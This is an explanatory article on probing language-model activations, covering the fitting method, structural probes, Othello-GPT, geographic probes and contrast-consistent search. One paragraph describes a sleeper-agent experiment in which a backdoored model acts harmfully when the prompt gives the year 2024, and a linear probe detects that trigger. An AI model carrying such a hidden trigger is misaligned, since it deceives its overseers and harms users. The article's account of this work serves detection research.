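# Designing probes for large language models

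## What is a probe, and why is one needed?

A probe is a small model that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information is there. In work on large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, a probe takes the numbers that the model computes while processing a text and uses them to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a statement is true. The language model itself stays unchanged. Researchers first used probes, around 2015, to study what neural networks represent about grammar and word meaning. Today they also use them to look for behaviour that does not show in a model's answers.

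A probe is needed because a language model's rules come from an automatic training process rather than a programmer, and they are in a form that people cannot simply read.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a large open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens and uses a vector of 6,144 numbers for each token.

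Each layer then updates every vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from elsewhere in the text: it compares a "query" computed from the current token with "keys" computed from that token and the ones before it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of those tokens' information to the current vector. The second step, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the two steps in this way, leaving out some rescaling:

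h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h denotes the vectors entering the layer and h_next the vectors leaving it. Both steps only add to the vectors, so a token's vector after layer 20 is its starting vector plus everything the attention and MLPs in those 20 layers have contributed. This running sum is the residual stream, and the list of numbers it holds for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

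### Why the weights do not read like a program

The entries of all those matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. Training starts with random values, and no engineer assigns a purpose to any particular weight. The model predicts the next word, an algorithm adjusts every parameter to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains.

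A large language model also has very many parameters. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model announced on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, of which 55 billion are used to process any one token, according to Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The file takes up 2.22 terabytes at 16-bit precision, according to the figures in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Reading one parameter per second would take about 35,000 years and would explain little, because a single weight, unlike a line in a program, has no meaning that a reader can look up. It is one factor in one multiplication, and its effect depends on thousands of others.

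Some researchers try to interpret weights directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the weight matrices of a four-layer model into subcomponents, starting with 38,912 of them. Those matrices hold about 28 million weights, and GLM-5 has about 26,000 times as many.

Activations are easier to study, because they belong to a particular text and a researcher can compare them between texts. GLM-5 has 78 main layers, so each token produces 78 × 6,144 = 479,232 residual-stream values. Assuming a 500-word page is about 650 tokens (the ratio varies with the language and the vocabulary), one page produces roughly 311 million values. This counts the residual stream once per layer and excludes the intermediate values that attention and the MLPs compute.

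Researchers can inspect every one of these numbers, but together, as Quanta Magazine puts it, they "don't add up to an explanation". Early studies found single units whose values tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, but later work found that many units respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. This is one reason researchers now look for patterns spread over many numbers, though Barez and colleagues also cite recent findings that the wider space inside the MLPs is easier to interpret as it stands. A probe uses labelled examples to search for such a pattern.

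### The standard recipe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the formal definition. Let f be the original model and f_l(x) its activations at layer l for an input x. A probing classifier is a second function, g, that maps f_l(x) to a property z. The researcher fits g on a dataset of inputs labelled with z, using f only to supply the activations.

In practice the work goes as follows, here with the truth of simple statements as the property.

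1. Choose the property and decide what counts as having it. "True" might mean that a sentence of the form "The city of X is in Y" is correct according to an atlas.
2. Collect texts with labels, some true and some false, and keep other differences between the two groups small. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, teaching material from a research group that works on interpretability, gives the example of a probe for mentions of France: if most of the France texts also mention Paris, the probe may detect Paris instead.
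3. Run the language model on every text and save the activation at one layer and one token position. The last token is a common choice, because attention can by then have gathered information from the whole statement.
4. Fit the probe on one part of the examples, with the language model's weights frozen.
5. Test it on held-out data, the examples that played no part in the fit. Bau Lab suggests 80% of the examples for fitting, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test.

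The final score depends on the choice of g and the probing dataset as well as on the language model. Belinkov stresses this point, which is easy to forget when a paper reports a single percentage.

### Two ways to fit a linear probe

Most probes for language models are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a separate weight and adds up the products to get a score. The weights form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

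Logistic regression turns the score into a probability. For an activation h, probe weights w and a constant b,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h is the weighted sum and p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. The fit looks for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

over the n labelled examples, with y = 1 for examples that have the property and y = 0 for the rest. The part in square brackets penalises confident mistakes heavily. The last term, whose strength λ the researcher sets, penalises large weights. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima in which an optimiser could get stuck.

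The difference of means needs no optimiser at all:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation of the examples with the property, and μ₀ is the average of those without it. The score of an activation h is d · h. The averages don't capture how the examples scatter around them, while logistic regression fits its weights to the individual examples, especially those near the boundary.

One way to judge either probe is to set a cut-off and count correct answers. A common alternative is the AUROC, which needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

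### An example by hand

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, and a researcher recorded them for three true statements and three false ones.

| Statement | Activation | Score d · h |
|---|---|---|
| True 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| True 2 | (3, 2) | 4.5 |
| True 3 | (1, 3) | 1.5 |
| False 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| False 2 | (1.5, 2) | 2.25 |
| False 3 | (0, 3) | 0 |

The true statements average (2, 2) and the false ones average (0.5, 2), so d = (1.5, 0). The second number has the same average in both groups, so it doesn't affect the score, which is 1.5 times the first number.

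The AUROC is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement has the higher score. There are nine pairs here, and the true statement scores higher in all except True 3 (1.5) against False 2 (2.25), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy at a single cut-off is a different measure, and here it is lower. With the cut-off halfway between the two class averages, at 1.875, True 3 falls below it and False 2 above it, so the probe classifies four of the six statements correctly.

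No other linear probe could achieve a higher AUROC here. The activation of False 2 lies halfway between those of True 1 and True 3, so any linear probe gives it the average of their scores and can never rank it below both. Without the penalty λ, the weights of logistic regression grow without limit along the direction (2, 1), which gives all three statements the same score. That direction also has an AUROC of 8/9, although it uses the second number, which the difference of means ignores. Two probes can therefore have the same AUROC on the same examples but point in different directions.

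The calculations above used the same six statements for fitting and scoring, which a real study would avoid because the difference of means favours the examples it was fitted on. On those examples, the gap between the two average scores equals the squared length of d, so it is positive for any labels, even random ones, unless the two averages coincide. Even a single example can pull the direction towards itself. In the table, True 3 scores 1.5, a third of the way from the average score of the false statements (0.75) to that of the true ones (3). If we leave True 3 out of the fit, d becomes (2, −0.5) and True 3 scores 0.5, only about an eighth of the way from the average of the false statements (0) to that of the two remaining true ones (4.25).

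The danger is much greater with real activations. When each activation has 6,144 numbers and there are only a few hundred examples, some weighted sum of those numbers will perfectly separate the examples under almost any labelling. A perfect score on the fitting data is then no evidence that the probe has found a pattern that holds beyond those examples, and testing for one requires new examples.

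The same arithmetic works on full-size models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but harmfully when it gives 2024. The researchers took the difference between the mean activations for prompts in which the assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and those in which it answers no. These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Projecting the activations for new inputs onto the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two kinds of input lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence that this direction represents danger or deceit.

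### Where the method came from

The name "probe" goes back to work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input chose the wrong category for 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, then fell almost continuously to 31% after the last.

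This looks paradoxical, because later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones. Each layer computes only from the previous layer's output, so information can be lost but never gained. Alain and Bengio's answer was that a probe measures how easy information is to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture. "Decodable" therefore always means decodable by a given kind of probe, since a linear probe may fail where a more flexible one succeeds on the same activations.

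They also found that probes can do well on an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, random layers alone reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. Later researchers added comparisons such as control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, to measure how much of a score the probe can produce by itself.

Belinkov traces probing in language research to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who fitted classifiers to word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the internal states of a translation network, to find out how much syntax it had learned without having it built in. Other groups probed vectors for whole sentences. The image work appeared at about the same time, but language research did not get the method from it. When transformers arrived, researchers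 already had probing tasks and practices to apply to them. Early papers often inferred how a network did its job from a good probe score alone, and much of the later literature tries to correct that inference.

### Decodable, used, frequent

A probing result can bear on three questions, and the evidence for one of them does not settle the others.

The standard recipe tests whether the property is decodable. A high score on held-out data means that this kind of probe can predict the labels from these activations, but the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the property. If the score is low, the information may still sit at another layer, or in a form that a linear probe cannot reach, so Barez and colleagues say that a poor score does not justify the conclusion "the property is not encoded".

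A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer takes up. Bau Lab gives the example of a probe that predicts the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy. It would be odd to conclude that the model uses the vowel count to choose the next word. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to intervene, changing the activation during processing to see whether the output changes. An intervention may also have a strong effect at a layer where a linear probe did no better than guessing, if the model handles the property nonlinearly.

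A probe can be used to estimate a property's prevalence, the true share of a collection of texts or conversations that has it, rather than to study the model's workings. The data used to fit the probe usually can't show this, because researchers tend to balance it so that half the examples have the property. A good AUROC doesn't show it either, because it measures only how examples rank against each other. For example, if a probe wrongly flags 2% of conversations that lack the property, it will flag 20,000 out of a million even when none of them has it.

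## How is an idea about a model turned into a probing experiment?

The standard recipe needs a property with a label for every text, but ideas about language models often don't specify one. "The model represents grammar" and "the model keeps track of the game" don't give a probe anything to predict, and no result would show that they are wrong. Much of the creative work in probing is finding a quantity that a probe should be able to read if the idea is right but not if it is wrong. Researchers have used distances between words, the squares of a game board, coordinates on a map and pairs of contradictory answers.

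### Grammar as distance

Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a dependency tree, in which a line, or edge, joins each word to the word it depends on. One word, usually the main verb, is the root. Earlier probes had looked for pieces of grammar, such as a word's part of speech. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether the vectors a language model computes for the words of a sentence contain the whole tree.

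They turned the tree into numbers by counting edges. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, and these distances are enough to rebuild the tree, because two words at distance 1 must be neighbours. In the sentence "The dog near cats barked", "barked" is the root, "dog" depends on "barked", "The" and "near" depend on "dog", and "cats" depends on "near". The distances are:

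| | The | dog | near | cats | barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| near | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| cats | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| barked | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

"Cats" is next to "barked" in the sentence but three edges away in the tree, while the subject, "dog", is only one edge from "barked". Vectors that encoded only word order would therefore give the wrong distances.

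The hypothesis is that one matrix B, the same for all sentences, moves the word vectors to positions where squared distance equals tree distance:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors of words i and j. The right-hand side multiplies their difference by B and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but Coenen and colleagues (2019) gave a geometrical reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Suppose "barked" is at the origin and each edge of the tree is a step of length one, perpendicular to all the others. "Dog" is then one step from the origin, and "cats" is three steps away in three different directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of steps between them. Unsquared distances cannot match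 the number of steps even in this small tree. "Dog" is one step from "The", "near" and "barked", and those three are two steps from one another, so "dog" would have to be the midpoint of each pair, which is impossible for three separate points.

To fit B, Hewitt and Manning used newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection in which linguists had already marked the grammar. They minimised

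Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where d_T is the tree distance and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² allows for the larger number of word pairs in long sentences. For each test sentence they then joined the words with the tree that had the smallest total predicted distance, and counted how many of its edges were correct.

The probe got 82.5% of the edges right using vectors from layer 15 of the larger version of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. It got 77.0% right using vectors from ELMo, an older type of network. Joining each word to the next gets 48.9% right. A second matrix, fitted so that the squared length of a word's vector matched its depth in the tree, identified the root in 90.1% of sentences at layer 16 of BERT.

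To test whether the probe itself had learned to parse using only the identity of the words, Hewitt and Manning fitted it to ELMo's initial word vectors, which contain no information from the rest of the sentence. It scored 26.8%. Passing those vectors through a randomly initialised layer raised the score to 59.8%. This is well above the word-order figure, so part of the tree is available without any learned grammar, but it is still 17 points below trained ELMo.

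Reviewers of the paper raised a different objection, that a probe could simply predict which word each word depends on. Hewitt and Manning agreed, and said that a deep neural network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better. But they wanted to test a much stricter claim, that one simple geometrical rule gives the distance between every pair of words. The strict form also let them measure how many dimensions the tree needs, by limiting the number of rows in B. Accuracy stopped rising at 64 or 128 rows, although the vectors had 768 or 1,024 entries. A deep parser would not have shown that such a small part of the space is enough.

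### A board the model never saw

In a board game, the moves determine the position, so there is a complete record of the situation that a model should be tracking. Nobody has such a record for ordinary text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so the disc on a square may change colour many times, and finding the legal moves requires knowing which player holds which squares.

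Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start out full). After training on 20 million synthetic games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games could not explain this. The researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the possible four, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

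The model might have learned a large set of correlations between moves, or it might compute the board position and derive the legal moves from it. If it computes the position, a probe should be able to read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty.

Linear probes could not do this well. At the best layer they got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% with an untrained network. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer. Its error fell to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

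The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the objection that a nonlinear probe can do its own computation, so the probe may have worked out the board rather than the model. The comparison with an untrained network only partly addresses this, because training might have made the list of moves easier for the probe to read without producing a representation of the board.

Li and colleagues therefore also changed the board inside the model. For one square in a partial game, they adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe classified the square as the other colour. They repeated this at every layer from a middle one onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back information from before the change. If the edited board has N legal moves, the model's N most likely moves should now be exactly those. The researchers counted every illegal move in that list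 and every legal move missing from it. Measured against the edited board, the model averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it, over 1,000 cases. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No such position appeared in the training data, so the model could not have memorised which moves go with it.

#### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same model but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it was. The table below gives the best accuracy at any layer.

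| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A short calculation shows why the choice of labels can matter so much. Suppose one direction in the activations, m, is +1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for one of the opponent's, and another, t, is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe for "black" computes a·m + b·t + c, which must be positive for black discs, where (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and negative for white discs, where it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two scores in each pair add up to 2c, so c would have to be both positive and negative. No such probe exists, although the activations contain everything needed to work out the colour. A nonlinear probe can succeed by multiplying m by t.

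The 75% accuracy is close to what a probe would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of the others at random. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so such a probe would be right about 76% of the time.

The new labels made the intervention simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer, without gradient descent. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 of the nonlinear method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. These results answer the objection about the probe's own computation much better, because a linear probe only adds up numbers and the edit only adds a vector. Nanda says in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World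 Representation* that the core results took about 20 hours.

Nanda and colleagues took this as a more general warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are natural labels for a person looking at the board, but ownership is more useful to a network that must find the legal moves of whichever player comes next, because the same calculation then works for both players. They add that whether a representation is linear can depend on which quantity one has in mind. If a unit's activity equals the square of the distance between two objects, it represents distance nonlinearly but represents distance squared, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity, linearly.

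The board explains only part of what the model does. In the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, the model may have shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded. The board still had an effect in these positions, since editing it reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways of finding moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites later work that also found linear board representations in transformers with only one layer and one attention head.

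#### The 2025 re-examination

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that did not depend on probes. They argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations, and that a separate classifier for each square does not show how the model arranges the squares relative to one another. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. With the full synthetic dataset, every model's error rate for predicting the next move fell below 0.1%, while error rates for predicting two consecutive moves stayed between about 3% and 6%.

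Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. If different models all learn the board, their activations should match after such a map. They found the map without using any matched examples and obtained average cosine similarities of 73% to 97%. In two models, the square whose vector was most similar to a given square's vector was often next to that square on the board. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier studies gave.

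That seems too strong. The test compares models with each other, not with the board, and two networks that read the same moves may resemble each other for many reasons. The results include no pair of untrained networks for comparison. The models in this test had also trained on only 20,000 synthetic games, and Bart and Mistral, the most similar pair, still chose illegal moves 32% and 34% of the time. High similarity evidently doesn't require correct knowledge of the position. The interventions remain the better evidence that Othello-GPT uses a board, and the re-examination mainly adds that very different architectures can learn the game.

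### Places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on games, and its training could hardly have rewarded tracking anything but the board position. Ordinary text describes the world much less systematically, but it does contain traces of geography. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) point out in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* that people write about "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö", and that towns hit by the same flood appear in the same reports. A model that combines very many such traces might form something like a map.

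The prediction is that a linear function of a place name's activation gives the place's latitude and longitude. Liétard and colleagues took 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories, put each name into simple sentences such as "He lives in X", and averaged the activations of the last four layers. They tested two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, together with GPT-2. The results were poor, with average errors ranging from 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, accurate enough only to get the continent roughly right. Compared with a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates, the linear probe reduced the error for cities by 56% on the larger BERT, 36% on GPT-2 and 50% on Word2Vec, an older set of word embeddings. There was little sign that the newer models had learned a map, but larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones, which suggested that the result might change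 with model size.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, repeated the idea with the much larger Llama 2 models. They collected names of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, and, to study time, names of historical figures and artworks as well as news headlines. They fed each name or headline to the model, recorded the activation at its last token and fitted a linear regression to predict the coordinates or date from that activation. The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Probes on the largest model reached an R² of about 0.9 for places around the world but below 0.5 for places within New York City.

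A probe can get a high R² on a random split of the names even if the model has no map of the world. Suppose the activation for "Toulouse" encodes that it is French and nothing else about its location. If the fitting data includes other French towns, the probe can learn to place anything French in the middle of France. This would give a good score because most of the variation in world coordinates is between countries.

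Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probe was reading a map in the model or had only learned where each country lies. They fitted the probe without any places from one country and then applied it to that country, and did the same with American states, New York boroughs and periods of time. Only a probe that reads a map should be able to place a country that was absent from the fit. Errors rose considerably, especially for places, but the predictions remained better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing region in the right direction relative to the others but not at its true position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, while the probe memorises part of the conversion from those features to latitude and longitude.

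Another alternative is that the name itself gives the answer away. A place called "Saint-" something is probably not in Japan, and a probe might exploit this through nothing more than the spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe's R² against two other values. The floor is the R² that simple information, such as the text of the name, already allows. The ceiling is the best R² that the model's full input allows. The share of the range between them that the probe covers is

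U = (R²_probe − R²_floor) / (R²_ceiling − R²_floor)

If the ceiling is 0.9, a probe score of 0.6 is 25% of the way from the floor to the ceiling when the floor is 0.5, but 62.5% when the floor is 0.1. Garg applied a floor based on the text to four well-known probing studies on geography, Othello, truth and user demographics. Some of their claims held up, while the text largely explained others.

The ceiling matters when a researcher compares two datasets, such as New York and the world. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and probed for the total weight that the studies deserved. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The probe recovered 78% of the available range on the original data and 82% on the new data,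 so the lower R² does not show that the model's representation had got worse. Similarly, the low score for New York does not by itself show that the model represents the city less well than the world. The names of the city's cafés and street corners may contain less information about their locations.

### Truth without labels

The probes described so far must be fitted to correct answers, such as trees, boards or coordinates. This limits their use for finding out what a model has learned about questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed searching for truth by its logical properties instead. Exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a probe to look for a feature in the activations that obeys this rule, as any feature for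 truth should.

It starts from contrast pairs. Each yes-or-no question appears twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers record an activation for each version. They subtract the average over all "Yes" versions from every "Yes" activation and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes at the end. A linear probe with a logistic output then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The fit minimises the average over all questions of

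L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is there because a probe could satisfy the first by always answering 0.5. Some examples:

| Probe output | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choice | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| No choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

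The loss does not use the correct answers, which are needed only afterwards to check the result. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Its accuracy also stayed high when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

The loss nevertheless leaves something open. If a probe makes a clear and consistent choice on every question, swapping all its answers produces the same loss, so the method cannot distinguish "true" from "false" without outside help. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that the problem goes much further. Take any yes-or-no feature of the question, for instance whether it mentions a city, and write it as c = 1 or c = 0. Now consider a probe with

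p⁺ = c and p⁻ = 1 − c

The first term is [c − (1 − (1 − c))]² = 0. The second is min(c, 1 − c)² = 0, because either c or 1 − c is always zero, so the loss is at its minimum. This probe outputs "Yes" for every question that mentions a city and "No" for all others, regardless of the correct answer.

A linear probe can produce these outputs only if the activations have a direction for whether the given answer agrees with the feature, which is the same kind of combination as colour in Othello. Truth is also such a combination, since a question followed by "Yes" is a true statement only when "Yes" is the correct answer. CCS therefore depends on the model having already combined the given answer with the correct one, and nothing in the method favours truth over any other combination available in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues found that when they added one of two irrelevant words at random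 to the end of each question, the probe could learn which word was there, and that when the prompt included the opinion of an invented character, it could learn that opinion.

Burns and colleagues' accuracy figures remain valid for the prompts they used. The critique affects the method's original purpose, which was to answer questions without known answers, because a low loss on those questions does not establish that the probe is detecting truth.

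Contrast pairs are also useful when answers are available to check against. Developers often use a language model as a judge that rates or compares other texts, but its written verdicts are biased. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to the differences between contrasting prompts and used them in place of the written verdicts. They tested models from four families on six datasets of text quality and common-sense reasoning. Probes fitted with and without labels both consistently outperformed the written verdicts while using a similar amount of compute. The probes also performed well on new subject areas, and they could outperform judges that had received extra training on the same amount of data. Farquhar and colleagues' argument still applies to probes fitted without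 labels, but on such datasets a researcher would notice if the probe had found the wrong feature.

### Designing the input instead

Researchers also use "probe" to mean an input designed to test a model. *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance* (Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating artificial sequences, called data probes, from a random process with exactly known probabilities. The probability of each sequence is easy to calculate, unlike the true probability of an English sentence, which nobody knows. The supply of new sequences is also unlimited. The synthetic Othello games come close to this because they consist of random legal moves under known rules.

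Wang and colleagues' example process is a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the previous one. It has 128 possible tokens and an entropy rate of about 1 bit per token, meaning that the average surprise, −log₂ of a token's probability, is about 1. Long sequences from the chain should average close to that, and they treat 0.8 to 1.2 as typical. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the chain's output and had it generate sequences at different temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. They predicted that the average surprise would rise with temperature, with sequences going from too predictable to too unlikely, and stated beforehand that the claim would fail if it did not.

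In the example sequences, always taking the most likely token produced a repeating loop with an average of 0.69. Temperatures of 1 and 1.3 gave averages of 0.87 and 0.98, within the typical range, and 1.5 gave 1.41. Sampling at temperature 1 matches the training objective and should roughly reproduce the chain, but over many sequences the model's output was more predictable than the chain's. This difference was detectable only because the chain's probabilities were known.

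Wang and colleagues argue that generating sequences artificially lets a researcher change one statistical property at a time, which real text rarely permits. Critics may say that such sequences are too far from language, with its facts, context and style, for the results to carry over. Before carrying over a result, Wang and colleagues require the predicted effect to appear in the artificial data and again in a matched test on real text. Their own example does not meet this requirement yet. Ordinary GPT-2 also became repetitive at one extreme and lost the topic at the other, but they compared its text with the artificial sequences only by reading it.

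A data probe doesn't examine activations, but it can be combined with an ordinary probe, which does. If the researcher built the process that generates the text, the correct label is available at every token, and the ordinary probe can test whether the model tracks it.

### Predictions that could have failed

Each of these designs tests a prediction that the results could have contradicted, and in some cases they did. Linear probes failed to read black and white from Othello-GPT, and the relabelling by Nanda and colleagues explained why. The map probes were less accurate on countries left out when the probes were trained, which weakened the claim that the model has a world map in ordinary coordinates. For CCS, the prediction that could have failed was that the probe's choices would agree with the correct answers, and checking this requires labels. A low loss was not a real test, because a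 probe can reach it by reading an irrelevant feature.

Before recording any activations, a researcher can check a planned experiment in the same way by writing down the score to expect if the idea is false. For the parse trees, that meant working out what score word order alone would give. If a probe would reach the hoped-for score using only the spelling of the names, or on an untrained network, the experiment needs a different prediction.

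## Which activations should a probe read, and what form should it take?

A text of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 residual-stream activations in a model with 32 layers, and most probes read only a few of them. The researcher has to choose a layer, one or more token positions, a way to combine several tokens into one score, and the form of the probe. Researchers usually start with the residual stream, but a probe can also read other quantities, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes each activation using a few units out of a large set).

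### The layer

In the early layers, attention has had few steps to combine information from different words. Near the end, the residual stream increasingly represents the token that the model is about to produce, so a probe for the answer to a sum might succeed there just by reading the coming output. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a study of arithmetic in three models, therefore repeated its analysis after removing the direction that corresponds to the answer token.

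Many researchers start with a layer near the middle of the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer about 44% of the way through each of three models before their experiments. When they later tried ten depths, the chosen layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in every model. But the middle is not always best. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared three layers in each of three other models and got the best average from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

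The best layer can also depend on which token the probe reads. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) examined probes that trace the source of an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe relied most on layer 14 when it read the last token of a name and on layer 16 when it read the first token of the model's answer.

A researcher who tries every layer should choose between them without using the final test data. With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If 32 layers gave independent results, the highest AUROC among 32 useless probes would average about 0.58. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces this upward bias but does not remove it.

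A probe can also use several layers. In *Telling FIBS*, a study of probes for false statements, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and averaged the results. All six layers met their requirement of a fitting loss below 0.6, which they set because a constant guess on balanced data has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

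### The token position

Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so a probe at "Paris" in "Paris is in Italy" cannot detect that the statement is false. The last token is the safest choice for judging a whole statement. However, in a chat it may be a formatting marker, and the model also uses its activation to predict the next token.

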